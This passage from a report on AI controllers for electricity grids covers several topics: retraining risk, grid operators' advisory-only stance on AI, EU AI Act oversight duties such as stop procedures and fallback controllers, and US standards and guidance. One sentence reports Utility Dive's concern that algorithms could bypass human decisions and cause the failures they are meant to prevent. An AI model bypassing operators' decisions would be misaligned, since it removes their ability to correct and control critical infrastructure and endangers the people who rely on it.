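Retraining a controller makes the evidence for its safety out of date. The Jiangsu team updated its models twice a week, and Luo and colleagues retrained theirs daily. Every update produces a slightly different controller, which may fail where the previous one succeeded. Before each update, engineers should run the new version on a fixed set of recorded emergencies and keep the old version ready. They should do the same after recalibrating sensors. At one of the cooling sites, recalibration made the temperature readings jump, although the plant itself had not changed.

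### Where grid operators stand in 2026

Grid operators publicly support AI as a source of advice. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, held a summit on the subject on 15 October 2026. PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote afterwards in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," and added that the operator's discretion matters more than ever. Khan lists uses such as planning outages, improving forecasts, assessing transformers and training operators. PJM already uses a Google tool to review applications from new power plants.

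Other operators have taken a similar position:

- **Texas:** ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes software that gives operators real-time insights and recommendations. The operator is also working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connecting new plants and customers, according to Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*.
- **Great Britain:** NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* expects software that recommends switching actions to become an essential daily tool. Finding good combinations by hand gets harder once two or three actions are involved. The project recommends that operators around the world develop such a tool together.

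Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds similar AI tools to manage grid operations, speed up connection studies and support operators in real time.

Advice has risks too. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a New York audit of utilities' use of AI that warned of a "growing dependency". Utility Dive also describes a concern that algorithms could bypass human decisions and cause the failures they are supposed to prevent.

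### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act treats some of these controllers as high-risk, a category that includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introduction describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's safety but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A switching controller that acts only to prevent overloads fits this description well, and better than software that only saves energy on cooling. However, the Act's general definition also covers components whose failure would endanger people or property.

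Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. On a grid, switching off the learned controller may not be enough, because the grid stays in the configuration left by the controller's last switching action. The stop procedure therefore needs a fallback controller or an operator who can take over from that configuration. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

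These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure.

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards, subject to federal approval. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC sent to the Department of Energy after a 2023 executive order on AI, concentrates on how AI could help keep the grid reliable. NERC's proposed standards for AI data centres instead address the effect of very large customers on the grid. They would apply to computing sites that use at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In October 2026, they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal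 regulators.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA has published principles for using AI in systems that control physical equipment. Wills summarises them for the power industry in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*. They begin with understanding AI and considering whether to use it. The principles are guidance and don't set a test that a learned controller must pass before it can operate a grid.
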